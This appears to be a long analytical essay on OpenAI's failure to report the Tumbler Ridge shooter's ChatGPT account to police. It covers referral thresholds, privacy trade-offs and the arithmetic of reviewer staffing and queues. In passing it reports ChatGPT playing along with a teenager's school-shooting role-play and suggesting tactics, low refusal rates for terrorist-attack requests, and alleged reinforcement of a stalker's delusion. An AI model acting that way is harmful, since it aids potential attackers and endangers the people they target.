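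It is also uncertain what officers would have found in June. In a later article, Mother Jones reports that Van Rootselaar's conversations about building and using firearms continued until February 2026. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Washington State resident for conspiracy to commit murder, alleging that the resident gave Van Rootselaar advice and money during the six months before the attack. The defendant has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, much of the preparation happened after the ban, and a search in June might not have found any of the weapons she used.

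The two allegedly talked every day through private messages on Discord, a chat platform, where OpenAI could not have seen them. A referral to police in June would have come about two months too early to expose these conversations. A referral in November, prompted by the second account, might have led police to them. The failure to notice her return may therefore have mattered more than the decision not to report her in June, although police might have taken a second report more seriously if they already had one from June.

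A referral can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Suppose the report must reach the right detachment, officers must act on it, they must find grounds to intervene, and the intervention must still have an effect eight months later. If each of these four steps has a 60 per cent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the referral prevents the attack about 13 per cent of the time. Almost anyone would accept the distress of a police visit for a one-in-eight chance of saving eight people.

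But OpenAI did not know in June that Van Rootselaar would go on to kill people. If only one in 100 users who wrote similar things would go on to attack anyone, the company would have to make about 770 referrals to prevent one attack. That is a heavy burden if each referral sends officers to somebody's home, but a much lighter one if the police check their own records first and drop most of the cases. Van Rootselaar's records would have shown the apprehensions and the seized guns, which is probably the best reason to think a referral would have been worthwhile.

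Some of the uncertainty may disappear. B.C. RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation* (2026) shows that in July investigators were still analysing her devices and collecting data from her online accounts, with help from the FBI, and that a coroner's inquest was to follow. The local officers may be able to say what they would have done with a report from OpenAI. But no inquiry can establish whether she would have found another way to carry out the attack.

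### OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February 2026. Ministers left disappointed that the company had offered no "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. "Of course, a failure occurred here," Solomon said the next morning, The Logic reported. He would not comment on OpenAI's culpability while the police were investigating.

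Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent Solomon a letter on 26 February promising further changes. Besides improving its detection systems, OpenAI would work with the Canadian government and experts on its referral criteria, which it had already loosened. It would also set up direct points of contact with Canadian police and have ChatGPT refer users in distress to services in their own country or region.

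The direct contacts should help with urgent cases, in which OpenAI might otherwise lose hours finding the right police force. They would have made no difference in June 2025, because OpenAI had decided not to contact the police. Better detection of returning users is more relevant to what went wrong, but the letter sets no deadline for it and offers outsiders no way to tell whether it has worked.

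O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today. This comes close to admitting that the conversations justified a report and that the old rules were at fault. But OpenAI said this after the attack, when it knew what the user had done, and reviewers who don't know the outcome might still disagree about the same conversations. BetaKit reports that OpenAI had not shared the contents of the conversations with the Canadian government, so the ministers could not judge for themselves.

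At least some of the rule changes seem to have come before the attack. If the company had then reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence under the looser test, it might have found the June account and reported it while Van Rootselaar was still alive. Nothing in the letter indicates that it did.

In early March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the company would not comment on the request, but that Sam Altman had told the minister the reassessment was already under way. Solomon also asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to assess OpenAI's new protocols. *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (CBC News,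 2026) reports that, according to the minister, Altman agreed to let Canadian experts into the company's safety office.

Starting with the accounts OpenAI had banned for violence would be more practical than rereading every flagged message, which could be an enormous job because a flag may just as easily concern fraud or copyright. It would also have been enough to find Van Rootselaar's account. The dates mentioned in some old threats would have passed, but her case shows that a conversation can still be worth reporting months later.

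In a letter to the town dated 23 April, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Newton in *OpenAI's Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community*. The local newspaper Tumbler RidgeLines published the letter, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was authentic. Altman had promised Eby the letter a month earlier, according to CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO sends apology letter to Tumbler Ridge*. Apologising for the company's silence does not amount to accepting that a report would have stopped her, and OpenAI denies the allegations in lawsuits brought by victims and their families.

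## When a threat counts as imminent: the cases OpenAI staff disputed in 2025

In the summer of 2025, around the time OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account, staff from its investigations, operations, product policy and legal departments met to decide when the company should report users to police. They worked through about ten cases. According to Mint's summary of a Wall Street Journal story that relied on people familiar with the matter, OpenAI reported a teenager in Tennessee but not one in Texas.

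The investigators wanted to contact the authorities far more often than the company then did. The legal team wanted more privacy for users, reportedly echoing views that Altman had expressed internally. This split is unsurprising, since investigators spend their time on the most alarming conversations while lawyers have to defend a rule that covers everybody. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that plaintiffs in a later group of lawsuits claim another department, the global affairs team led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. OpenAI denies the claims.

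Arguing over real cases is a sensible way to settle criteria, because people who agree that a threat must be "imminent" may find that they mean different things by the word. However, cases that reach a meeting of several departments are unusual, so a rule that fits ten of them may work badly for the many more cases that a reviewer has to decide alone in a few minutes.

### Tennessee and Texas

OpenAI had already contacted police about a Tennessee high-school student who appeared to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. A Texas teenager would come home from school and ask ChatGPT to role-play a scenario in which he shot his teachers and classmates. Some sessions lasted hours. He uploaded images of himself holding a gun, a map of his school's layout, and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing along with their boyfriends. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities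 about him.

To judge such a case, a reviewer would want to know what the user intends, whom he might attack, what he would use, when he would act, and whether he could do it.

| | Tennessee student | Texas teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Appeared to be planning an attack | Described it as fantasy |
| Target | A school | His own school, including teachers and classmates |
| Means | Not reported | A gun, shown in his own photos |
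| Timing | Not reported | No date reported |
| Capability | Not reported | Apparent access to a gun, a map, and a reason to be in the building |
| OpenAI's decision | Reported to police | Not reported to police |

The reported evidence about the Texas teenager is more detailed on target, means and capability than the evidence about the Tennessee student, but it points less clearly to a plan. No attack date is known in either case. This does not prove that OpenAI was inconsistent, because the gaps in the Tennessee column may only reflect what the Journal's sources chose to pass on. The student could have given ChatGPT a date and named a weapon. But if the published descriptions are roughly right, the decisions depended on whether the user seemed to be planning or fantasising.

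The Texas teenager gave reviewers some reason to believe he was fantasising. One of the Journal's sources recalled that he would invite ChatGPT to "fantasize about shooting up my school", and most people would not describe a plan that way. He also seems to have returned to the scenario repeatedly without acting on it. His choice of a real school is consistent with fantasy too, since many people imagine revenge on people they know, and a real setting may make the fantasy more satisfying.

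The uploads are harder to dismiss as fiction, because a story about a school shooting doesn't need an accurate map of the author's own school or a picture of him with a gun. The map and picture suggest that he wanted the fantasy to match his real circumstances as closely as possible, which would also make it useful as a rehearsal. The reviewers could not tell from the images whether the gun was real or loaded, or whether it belonged to someone in the house.

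ChatGPT had also made the evidence harder to interpret. It played along with the teenager and suggested tactics for the imagined attack, so the scenario may have looked more like a plan than anything he would have written alone. Even after separating his contributions from the chatbot's, a reviewer would find it hard to tell whether ChatGPT had only embellished a fantasy or had helped him think seriously about carrying out the attack.

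As far as OpenAI employees know, the Texas teenager has not committed any violence. That is some evidence that the decision was harmless, but not that it was reasonable, because his family could have noticed something and stepped in.

### Imminence, credibility and capability

A threat is imminent if the violence could happen soon, and credible if there is good reason to believe the person might carry it out. Capability is part of credibility, since a threat is harder to believe if the user has no weapon and cannot get near the victim. A threat can be credible without being imminent, as when a man has bought a gun and means to shoot his brother at a family reunion in ten months.

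OpenAI conflated imminence with planning when it explained the Tumbler Ridge decision in a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". But planning may go on for months before an attack. A reviewer who looks for imminent planning may look only for the final stage, when the user has chosen a day and has little left to prepare. By then there may be hardly any time for a report to reach the right police force.

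A reviewer can read "imminent" in at least two ways when a user gives no date. The stricter reading requires some sign that the attack will happen soon, such as a mention of tomorrow or a goodbye message. The looser one requires only that the user seems willing to attack and could do so at any moment without further warning. From what has been reported, the Texas teenager's case doesn't meet the stricter reading, but it might well meet the looser one, because he apparently had a gun within reach and went to the school he was writing about.

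The looser reading has to require evidence of intent as well as opportunity, because millions of Americans own guns and go to work or school, and nearly all of them could attack someone tomorrow. In the Texas case, staff disputed whether the user had that intent. Changing the definition of imminence would therefore have removed one objection to reporting him, but not the objection that he was only role-playing.

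OpenAI has since moved towards the looser reading. Its revised criteria no longer depend on a stated target, means and timing, and it says in the letter that they allow for a "potential risk of imminent violence". Taken literally, that is a very low threshold, because "potential", "risk" and "imminent" each allow that the violence may not happen. OpenAI probably did not intend reviewers to apply the phrase so literally, since elsewhere in the letter it still requires an imminent and credible risk.

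OpenAI says it would now report the Tumbler Ridge account. It has not said the same about the Texas teenager, but its current criteria seem to cover him too. He supplied a target and apparent means, and the lack of a date would no longer rule out a report.

A stated date can also make a message seem more dangerous than it is. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied that on Thursday they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle, the software her school used to monitor pupils' accounts, flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her message named a target and a day, and was more specific about timing than anything the Texas teenager is known to have written, but in context it was an offensive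 joke.

### The case for a high threshold

The girl's treatment shows why OpenAI's lawyers worried about unannounced police visits. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation. Two years later, her mother said she was still terrified of meeting one of the officers who arrested her.

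Her case involved school software rather than a chatbot provider, but Lurye also describes a teenager who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested the girl at school within hours. A company's report can therefore lead to an arrest over a private joke before anyone who knows the child has had much chance to explain it.

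Police can also learn of a ChatGPT conversation without a report from OpenAI. NDTV's *How To Kill My Friend* reports that police in Florida arrested a 13-year-old who had used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend. Gaggle, a school monitoring system, flagged the question and alerted a campus police officer. The boy said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him.

False alarms are common in this kind of monitoring. The Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which received more than 1,200 alerts from the monitoring software Gaggle over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and more than 200 came from homework. Similar monitoring of chatbots would presumably flag many essays and crime stories. Because these figures count alerts rather than reports to police, they support having a person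 check each flag, which OpenAI already does, more than they support any particular threshold for referring cases to police. Officials in Lawrence also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that lower reporting thresholds would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He also expects any such standard to spread to other intermediaries, including email and cloud storage services, and so to nearly everything people write. A user might accept that OpenAI reads threats typed into ChatGPT but object strongly to similar checks on a private diary.

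*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that people use chatbots to explore difficult emotions in private. If users who know about the policy believe that anything they write could lead to a police report, they will change what they write or stop writing it. Someone who is angry enough to imagine killing his boss may be safer if he can talk about it. A low threshold for reporting could also leave reviewers with fewer warning signs, because the users with the most to hide have the most reason to leave.

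The best reply to the privacy objection is that OpenAI had already read the Texas teenager's conversations. Not reporting him could not undo that, and it meant OpenAI knew about his fantasies but had told nobody who could help. A report would have reduced his privacy further, because police can do things to a person that OpenAI cannot, but that loss has to be weighed against a possible school shooting.

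Geist acknowledges that, with hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker would have been better than only banning her, but he thinks we should judge the company by its processes and whether it followed them. That is fair to the individual reviewers, who did not know what would happen, but less convincing as a defence of the company, which wrote the rules they had to follow. Geist's main proposal is that companies publish their standards and report their disclosures every year. This would let outsiders criticise those rules but would not settle how high the threshold should be.

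### The case for a low threshold

The investigators' side responds to the demand for a date by arguing that someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot when it will happen. He might use ChatGPT to think about the victims or to enjoy the idea of becoming notorious without mentioning a date, and he may not have chosen one. A rule that depends on stated timing catches people who happen to mention it, and they aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

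OpenAI also lacks information that police can often find quickly. Police might learn from their own records that officers had visited a user's home before, as they had in Tumbler Ridge. In the Texas case, they could also have asked the school about the teenager's behaviour and found out whether there was a gun in the house. Each answer could have made him look much more or much less dangerous. The company's uncertainty is therefore a weak reason for keeping a case to itself, since the facts that would settle the question may be outside the conversation, where more careful reading won't find them.

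A California lawsuit illustrates how little reviewers may do even when a user names people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman identified as Jane Doe is suing the company. She says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for activity related to mass casualty weapons. According to Doe, the human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it. The account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. Doe says she later sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and that the company acknowledged it was extremely serious but took no further action.

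The man was eventually arrested and charged with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. These are allegations in a complaint, and the reviewers may have had reasons Doe doesn't know about. But if the allegations are true, the problem went beyond a strict reading of "imminent", because the reviewers decided to let a user who had apparently listed his targets keep his account.

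The strongest objection to a low threshold is that police records can make a mistaken report worse. Suppose OpenAI reports a woman who has written an angry story about her landlord, and the police find that officers once took her to hospital during a breakdown. They may treat a harmless story as the latest sign of danger and arrive expecting violence. The visit will also leave a record, so a second mistaken report will look more serious than the first.

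More reports would also give police more work. CIGI notes that officers would have to gather the context needed to separate real threats from false ones. They can do this more easily than OpenAI, but they can't do it carefully for an unlimited number of people. If most reports are about fiction, officers may give all of them less attention, including the next one about someone like the Texas teenager. A low threshold works only if the police have the staff to check records and talk to people before deciding how to respond.

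### How reviewing compares with professional threat assessment

Specialists in threat assessment try to work out whether a person is moving towards violence and what might stop it. They pay close attention to what they call leakage, when someone reveals an intention to cause harm before acting on it. Mother Jones reports that mass shooters often do this on social media, and that many are also suicidal. This is a reason to take the Texas teenager seriously, because a future attacker's remarks may at first sound like boasting or fantasy.

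Although attackers often reveal their intentions, most people who say such things may never attack. Suppose 10,000 teenagers write to a chatbot about attacking their schools, and ten of them would do it. A method of assessment that correctly identifies nine of the ten and wrongly picks out only 5 per cent of the rest looks highly accurate. Yet the provider would report about 500 harmless teenagers along with the nine future attackers, so fewer than one report in 50 would concern a real attacker.

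Reducing the error rate among harmless teenagers from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would cut the mistaken reports to about 100, but roughly 11 out of 12 reports would still be mistaken. These numbers are invented, but whenever very few people in a group will become violent, even a small error rate among the others produces more mistaken reports than correct ones. Hiring better reviewers would help, but it would not eliminate the problem.

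Threat assessors have the same problem with rare events, but they can speak to the person and to people who know him, see whether his circumstances are getting worse, and change their minds. If he has lost his job and stopped seeing his friends, they can try to help with that without first proving that he would have attacked anyone. OpenAI's reviewer has to decide from the account alone and can do little to improve the user's life.

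Reviewers do have one advantage, because some users write so much. The Texas teenager's sessions might have revealed more about his violent thoughts than he would have told a counsellor. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, argues in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of a patient during the conversation, whereas an AI system merely has the conversation. He says companies therefore need a separate system to judge whether someone is role-playing, fantasising or serious. OpenAI has one, but a reviewer who reads the transcript later cannot ask the user what they meant.

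Software might help reviewers get through long conversations. Acklin (2025), in the *Journal of Threat Assessment and Management*, argues that AI could address well-known weaknesses in human judgement, including bias and the limited amount of information a person can process. The article is a case study using ChatGPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. A case study can show that a model can produce a useful analysis, but not how often it would mistake someone who only fantasises about violence for an attacker. If OpenAI used a model this way, it would also need to check whether the model underestimated the danger of violent role-play, as ChatGPT seems to have done in Texas.

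OpenAI says that outside experts, including some from law enforcement, helped it refine its criteria several months before February 2026. It is unclear whether any of them took part in the summer meeting. The departments Mint names are all ordinary parts of a technology company, and it would have been odd to settle the criteria without anyone who had assessed potential attackers professionally.

### Between a ban and a report to police

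The employees who wanted to report the Texas teenager and the leaders who refused may both have been partly right. He had given enough cause for concern that somebody outside OpenAI should have known, but that doesn't mean armed officers should have gone to his house that evening. Mint does not say whether OpenAI banned him, warned him or did something else.

OpenAI could at least have stopped the role-play. That would have ended ChatGPT's part in what might have been a rehearsal, without intruding on his privacy. Some of the company's plans from October 2026 would make such sessions less likely. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI is working on stricter limits on information that could be misused when it predicts that a user is under 18, even if the user's chats show no violent intent. ChatGPT could then refuse to add to a teenager's fantasy without OpenAI first having to decide whether it is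 sincere. Either way, he would still have the gun, if it was real, and nobody around him would know anything was wrong.

A parent could have found out about the gun much more easily than OpenAI, and could have locked it away. In its April 2026 procedure, OpenAI says that in some sensitive cases it may contact others who are "best positioned to help". But in the summer of 2025, it had not yet introduced the alerts it now sends to linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it may not have known who the user's parents were. Even if an alert reached a parent, the parent might ignore it, or might be the person the teenager was afraid of.

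Another option was to contact the school, where teachers or a counsellor might have known whether he had threatened anyone, and could have spoken to him without the police. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that schools should use his company's alerts in a similar way, to step in before a problem reaches law enforcement, and that he wished the 13-year-old's school had treated her joke as "a teachable moment". But her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2023 requiring any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to police immediately. Under such a law, a school that is told about a threat may have to report it to the police.

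CIGI describes a proposal for AI companies to send reports to an independent commission instead of the police. Trained threat assessors would sort through the reports, much as a Canadian government agency does with banks' reports of suspicious transactions. This would suit cases like the one in Texas, where the company had evidence it couldn't ignore but not enough to be confident of an attack. The commission would need access to at least some police records, because otherwise it would have to guess from the same conversations OpenAI had. It would also need strict limits on how long it kept its files, since they would contain sensitive information about many people who had done nothing.

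Without such a body, OpenAI could still have reported the Texas case to police, stating clearly that it had seen no date and that the user described the scenario as fantasy. It could have included ChatGPT's side of the conversation and asked officers to check their records and speak to the school before visiting him, though they would not have had to do so. This report would have carried all the risks of involving police, but it would have been more careful than a bare warning about a planned school shooting.

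## A school attack plan read after its date: backlog and reviewer capacity

In autumn 2026, an investigation by the Observer, a British newspaper, and its owner Tortoise reported that a teenager had planned a school attack and named the date. OpenAI's system flagged the plan, but the date had passed by the time a reviewer opened it.

The teenager had given a date for the attack, the detail that reviewers most often lack. His plan could have met even a strict definition of "imminent", but nobody reviewed the conversation until after that date. A late review still has some value, because someone who lets one date pass may choose another. The reviewer can check whether he has raised the subject again, and police may want to know about a plan he has only postponed.

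A former investigator told the Observer and Tortoise that the backlog of flagged conversations waiting for human review had stretched to months, and that the team had no round-the-clock cover. Sources put the team at anywhere from 12 to 60 people. These are insiders' recollections, and the former investigator's may be out of date. The range of team sizes is suspiciously wide, perhaps because some sources counted only the investigators and others counted everyone who reads flags. OpenAI's published account of its stages doesn't settle the team's size, although the company called the team "small" in August 2025.

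A backlog of several months takes a while to build up. Suppose a team can review 1,000 flags a week and receives 1,100. The backlog grows by 100 a week, so it takes two and a half years to reach 13,000 flags, or three months' work. If 1,500 arrive each week, it reaches that size in six months. If the former investigator is right, OpenAI was far short of reviewers, slightly short of them for a long time, or hit by a sudden surge in flags.

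If the team hired only enough reviewers to keep up with new flags, the backlog would stay at 13,000 and, with reviewers taking flags in order, each new one would still wait three months. With 1,000 flags arriving each week, the team would have to review 2,000 a week to clear the backlog in three months. Closing the old flags unread would also clear it, but would not make anyone safer.

Safety reviewers also have work besides threats of violence. A New York Times report, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes a period when OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. It was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. Far more users probably show suicidal intent than plan attacks, so a team that takes on both without growing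 will fall behind on all its work.

While a flag waits for review, the chatbot keeps answering the user. Tech Against Terrorism, a think tank, found that ChatGPT refused only 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80 per cent for other AI models, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news aggregator's account of a British public inquiry. The figure depends on which requests the testers chose, but if it is roughly right, a user whose flag waits for a month may keep getting help during that time. OpenAI's plan to end chats automatically could cut off some of that help before anyone opens the flag.

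### How many reviewers would be enough?

This example uses invented numbers, except for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose one user in a million, or 1,200 people, has a real plan to attack someone. A classifier flags 90 per cent of them and a small share of everybody else. Each flag takes ten minutes to review, so a reviewer working 40 hours a week can review 240.

| | Classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users | Classifier wrongly flags 0.001% |
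|---|---|---|
| Real plans flagged | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Real plans not flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Harmless users flagged | About 1.2 million | About 12,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | About 0.09% | About 8% |
| Reviewers needed | About 5,000 | About 55 |

The first classifier correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless users, but OpenAI would need about 5,000 people to read the conversations it wrongly flags, which is not feasible. The second finds no more real plans, but it correctly clears 99.999 per cent of harmless users, so a fairly small department could read the ones it wrongly flags.

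With the second classifier, whether reviewers could keep up depends on where their number falls in the sources' range of 12 to 60 people. About 13,080 flags would arrive each week. Sixty reviewers could read 14,400 and would just keep up, but twelve could read only 2,880. Their backlog would grow by 10,200 flags a week, and after ten weeks they would have about eight months' work waiting. With the first classifier, even 60 reviewers would read little more than 1 per cent of the flags.

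The number of users is uncertain. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a lower figure, more than 900 million a week, from a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. At 900 million, every count in the table falls by a quarter, and reviewing the first classifier's flags would still take 3,750 people.

Ten minutes per review may be much too short. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 2,500 words in that time, and the Texas teenager's sessions lasted hours. If the average review takes half an hour, handling the second classifier's flags takes about 164 reviewers instead of 55.

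The weakest assumption in the example is that one user in a million has a real plan. HeadTopics reports about 1,500 "violence fixated individuals", people obsessed with graphic violence online. If they all live in Britain, that is around 22 people per million, but an obsession with violence is much more common than a plan to commit it.

Other evidence suggests that one in a million is too high. OpenAI's 200-odd referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which HeadTopics describes as concerning credible and imminent attack planning, were discussed at the inquiry where Brian Fishman, the company's head of strategic risks policy, appeared. That is about 15 referrals a week, while the classifier in the example finds 1,080 real plans a week. The inquiry also saw a list of just over 30 mass casualty cases worldwide in which attackers had allegedly used AI, involving eleven models. Either real plans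 are rarer than the example assumes, or OpenAI misses most of them, or most never become definite enough for it to report.

If only one user in ten million has a real plan, the second classifier flags 108 people with real plans and about 12,000 harmless people. OpenAI would need 51 reviewers instead of 55, but fewer than 1 per cent of the flags they read would concern someone with a real plan. The workload depends almost entirely on the number of harmless users, so the provider would not save much on staff if attackers were rarer.

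Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, has a larger safety operation. Its users send 6.1 billion chat messages and spend 1.1 million hours in voice conversations every day, according to HeadTopics' *Roblox Allowed Users to Recreate Southport Attacker Avatars, Inquiry Told*. It has about 400 full-time safety employees, or roughly one for every 280,000 daily users, and thousands of contractors who help with moderation. By the sources' figures, OpenAI's team has one person for every 20 million to 100 million weekly users.

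The comparison is unfair to OpenAI, because Roblox's 400 people do many jobs besides reading flagged messages and OpenAI has safety staff outside this team. Even with 400 people, Roblox overlooked usernames containing the name of the Southport murderer or the date of his attack, which inquiry staff found with a rudimentary search.

### Order of arrival, severity or deadline

When reviewers can't read every flag promptly, the order in which they read them matters a lot. Suppose 1,000 flags are waiting, the team reviews 100 a day, and the message "I'm going to hurt him on Friday" joins the queue on Tuesday. If reviewers read flags in order of arrival, they will open it ten days later, a week after the Friday it mentions. Reading in order of arrival is easy to run and treats every flag alike, but with a backlog of months, reviewers will be late for nearly every threat that has a date.

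Sorting by severity gets the message read sooner. If 250 of the waiting flags have higher scores than the message, reviewers reach it in two and a half days, just as Friday begins. But if 30 new flags with higher scores also arrive each day, the message moves up only 70 places a day, and a reviewer opens it early on Saturday.

If more than 100 higher-scoring flags arrive each day, the message never reaches the front of the queue. A team could then report a very fast average response to its most serious flags while thousands of others went unread. The provider can prevent this by raising a flag's priority the longer it waits, or by setting aside part of each day for the oldest flags. Either measure leaves less time for the highest-scoring flags, but without one of them a moderately worrying conversation may wait forever.

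A high score also doesn't mean a case is urgent. A massacre scene in a novel may well score higher than a short, plain message about an attack on Friday. Software can pick out dates and weekdays fairly easily, and a provider could use them to put the nearest deadlines first. The teenager in the Observer's case had named the date of his planned attack, so a system that recognised it could have moved the flag up as the day approached.

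Sorting only by deadline would also fail, because it would put jokes that name a day ahead of flags from everyone who names none, including people who are already willing to attack. OpenAI loosened its referral test because users often don't discuss timing. For the same reason, a date should move a flag forward in the queue, but the lack of one should never send it to the back.

Crisis text lines have a similar problem when more people write in than their volunteers can answer. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, uses software to move the texters who seem to be in most danger ahead of those who wrote earlier. This is easier to get right than ranking chatbot flags because the texter wants to talk, so a volunteer can ask a direct question and quickly find out whether the software was correct. And if the software moves someone to the front by mistake, that person only gets a faster reply.

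### A second model before the human reviewer

A provider can have another model read each flagged conversation and dismiss the ones that are clearly harmless. This is one way to get from the first column of the table to something like the second. Suppose this model dismisses 99 per cent of the 1.2 million harmless conversations but also 5 per cent of the real plans. About 12,000 harmless conversations and 1,026 real plans would remain, which 55 people could read in a week.

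It also protects privacy, because employees would no longer read the conversations of nearly 1.2 million people. But the second model would discard 54 real plans that the first classifier had caught. The classifier would already have missed another 120, so reviewers would not see 174 of the 1,200 real plans.

The saving depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first. A classifier that reacts to violent words will flag a lot of crime fiction, and a model that reads the whole conversation should recognise most of it as fiction. But if both models learned from similar examples, they may both wrongly flag the same stories. If the second model dismisses only 90 per cent of the harmless conversations, 120,000 remain and the provider needs about 500 reviewers.

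Nobody would notice most of the wrongly dismissed plans. The provider could have people read a random sample of 1,000 dismissed conversations, but with 54 real plans among nearly 1.2 million, the sample would have less than a 5% chance of including any.

The provider would learn more by planting test cases. Staff could write conversations that contain realistic plans, feed them into the system and count how many reach a reviewer. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. But if staff write only obvious threats, they won't learn how well the model handles subtler ones.

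It would be safer to let the second model sort the queue but not dismiss flags. It could summarise long conversations, pick out any dates and suggest a priority, and a person would still make the decision. Its mistakes would then delay a review rather than close the case. With a backlog of months, however, this is only slightly safer, because a reviewer may not reach a low-priority flag until after the planned date of an attack.

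### Quick first readings and longer second ones

OpenAI already divides human review into stages, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose first reviewers spend two minutes on each of the 13,080 flags in the second column and pass a fifth of them to specialists, who spend half an hour on each. The first stage needs about 11 people and the second about 33, for a total of 44 instead of 55, and the serious cases get three times as much review time.

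A reviewer can recognise in two minutes that a boxer is talking about his next fight, but probably needs longer to recognise the danger in a man who has found a new home for his dog, because no single message reveals his intentions. Quick first readings tend to catch users who make open threats more often than those whose intentions emerge slowly, even though the latter may be more dangerous.

Losses also accumulate across stages. If the classifier, the first reviewer and the specialist each recognise 90 per cent of the real plans that reach them, the provider acts on about 875 of the 1,200, or 73 per cent. The success rate at each stage can therefore look respectable even though the system misses more than a quarter of the plans.

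Each stage also has its own queue. If the message about Friday waits a day each for a first reviewer, a specialist and someone to approve a referral, the police hear about it on Friday at the earliest. Fishman said that experts in OpenAI's legal team make the judgement calls, according to HeadTopics' account of his evidence. Adding first reviewers would not speed up a case waiting for a lawyer.

One remedy is to let a first reviewer who sees that the planned date is near skip the specialist and go straight to the person who can approve a referral. Reviewers might start using this route whenever they are unsure, which would gradually turn it into another queue. The provider could limit that by checking afterwards how often each reviewer used it and how those cases turned out. It would also have to avoid punishing reviewers for every false alarm, or they would stop using the route.

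### Nights and weekends

A team that works eight hours a day, five days a week, covers 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a flag that arrives at a random moment has about a three in four chance of arriving when nobody is working. If ChatGPT's classifier flags a threat at six on a Friday evening and the reviewer starts at nine on Monday, the threat goes unread for 63 hours, even with no backlog. ChatGPT's users are spread around the world, so at any hour it is evening or the weekend for many of them.

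Staffing one position around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, and realistically five or six allowing for holidays and illness. A provider that wants a first reviewer, a specialist and a lawyer available at any time therefore needs about 13 people before allowing for holidays. OpenAI's team was too small for this if the lower estimate of its size is right, but if the higher estimate is right, the lack of night cover was more of a choice.

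A reviewer working alone at night also needs a good deal of slack. When flags arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, the average wait, by a standard result in queueing theory, is *r*/(1 − *r*) times the average review length, where *r* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average ten minutes, the average wait is ten minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, an hour and a half when she is busy 90 per cent of the time, and more than 16 hours at 99 per cent. Giving an idle night reviewer some of the backlog is sensible only if she drops it when something urgent arrives.

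A cheaper arrangement is to have the software phone an investigator at home when a flag looks urgent. But with the second classifier, it would wake that person for about 11 false alarms for every real plan, and people woken by false alarms begin to assume the next one is false too. The provider could reserve calls for the highest scores or the nearest dates, but then nobody would review the conversation of the man who named no date until morning.

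Offices in several time zones would let people cover the night during their own working day. This is probably the best arrangement for a company as large as OpenAI, provided that each office can make the final decision, so that an office in Europe, for example, doesn't have to wait for a manager in California to wake up.

### What the work does to reviewers

The 240 reviews a week in the example leave no time for breaks, training or discussing difficult cases with colleagues. If a reviewer reads for 25 of her 40 hours, she completes 150 reviews, and the second classifier needs 88 reviewers instead of 55. A provider that plans for 55 will either build a backlog or press its reviewers to read faster.

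Reading faster is risky because real plans are so rare. With the first classifier, a reviewer would see one about every five weeks, after dismissing more than a thousand harmless conversations. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people are more likely to miss a target when it seldom appears. Reading conversations is a different task, but a reviewer who has correctly dismissed every conversation for a month could easily miss a real plan for the same reason.

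With the second classifier, she would read about 20 real plans a week. That should keep her alert, but she would be reading about four people a day who intend to hurt somebody, along with the violent stories and fantasies that make up much of the rest. This sort of work can cause lasting harm. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators who said that looking at violent and abusive material had damaged their mental health. Most of what a chatbot reviewer sees is text, which may be easier to bear than video. But she has to follow the user's reasoning and judge whether he means it, while a moderator can often remove a video after a glance.

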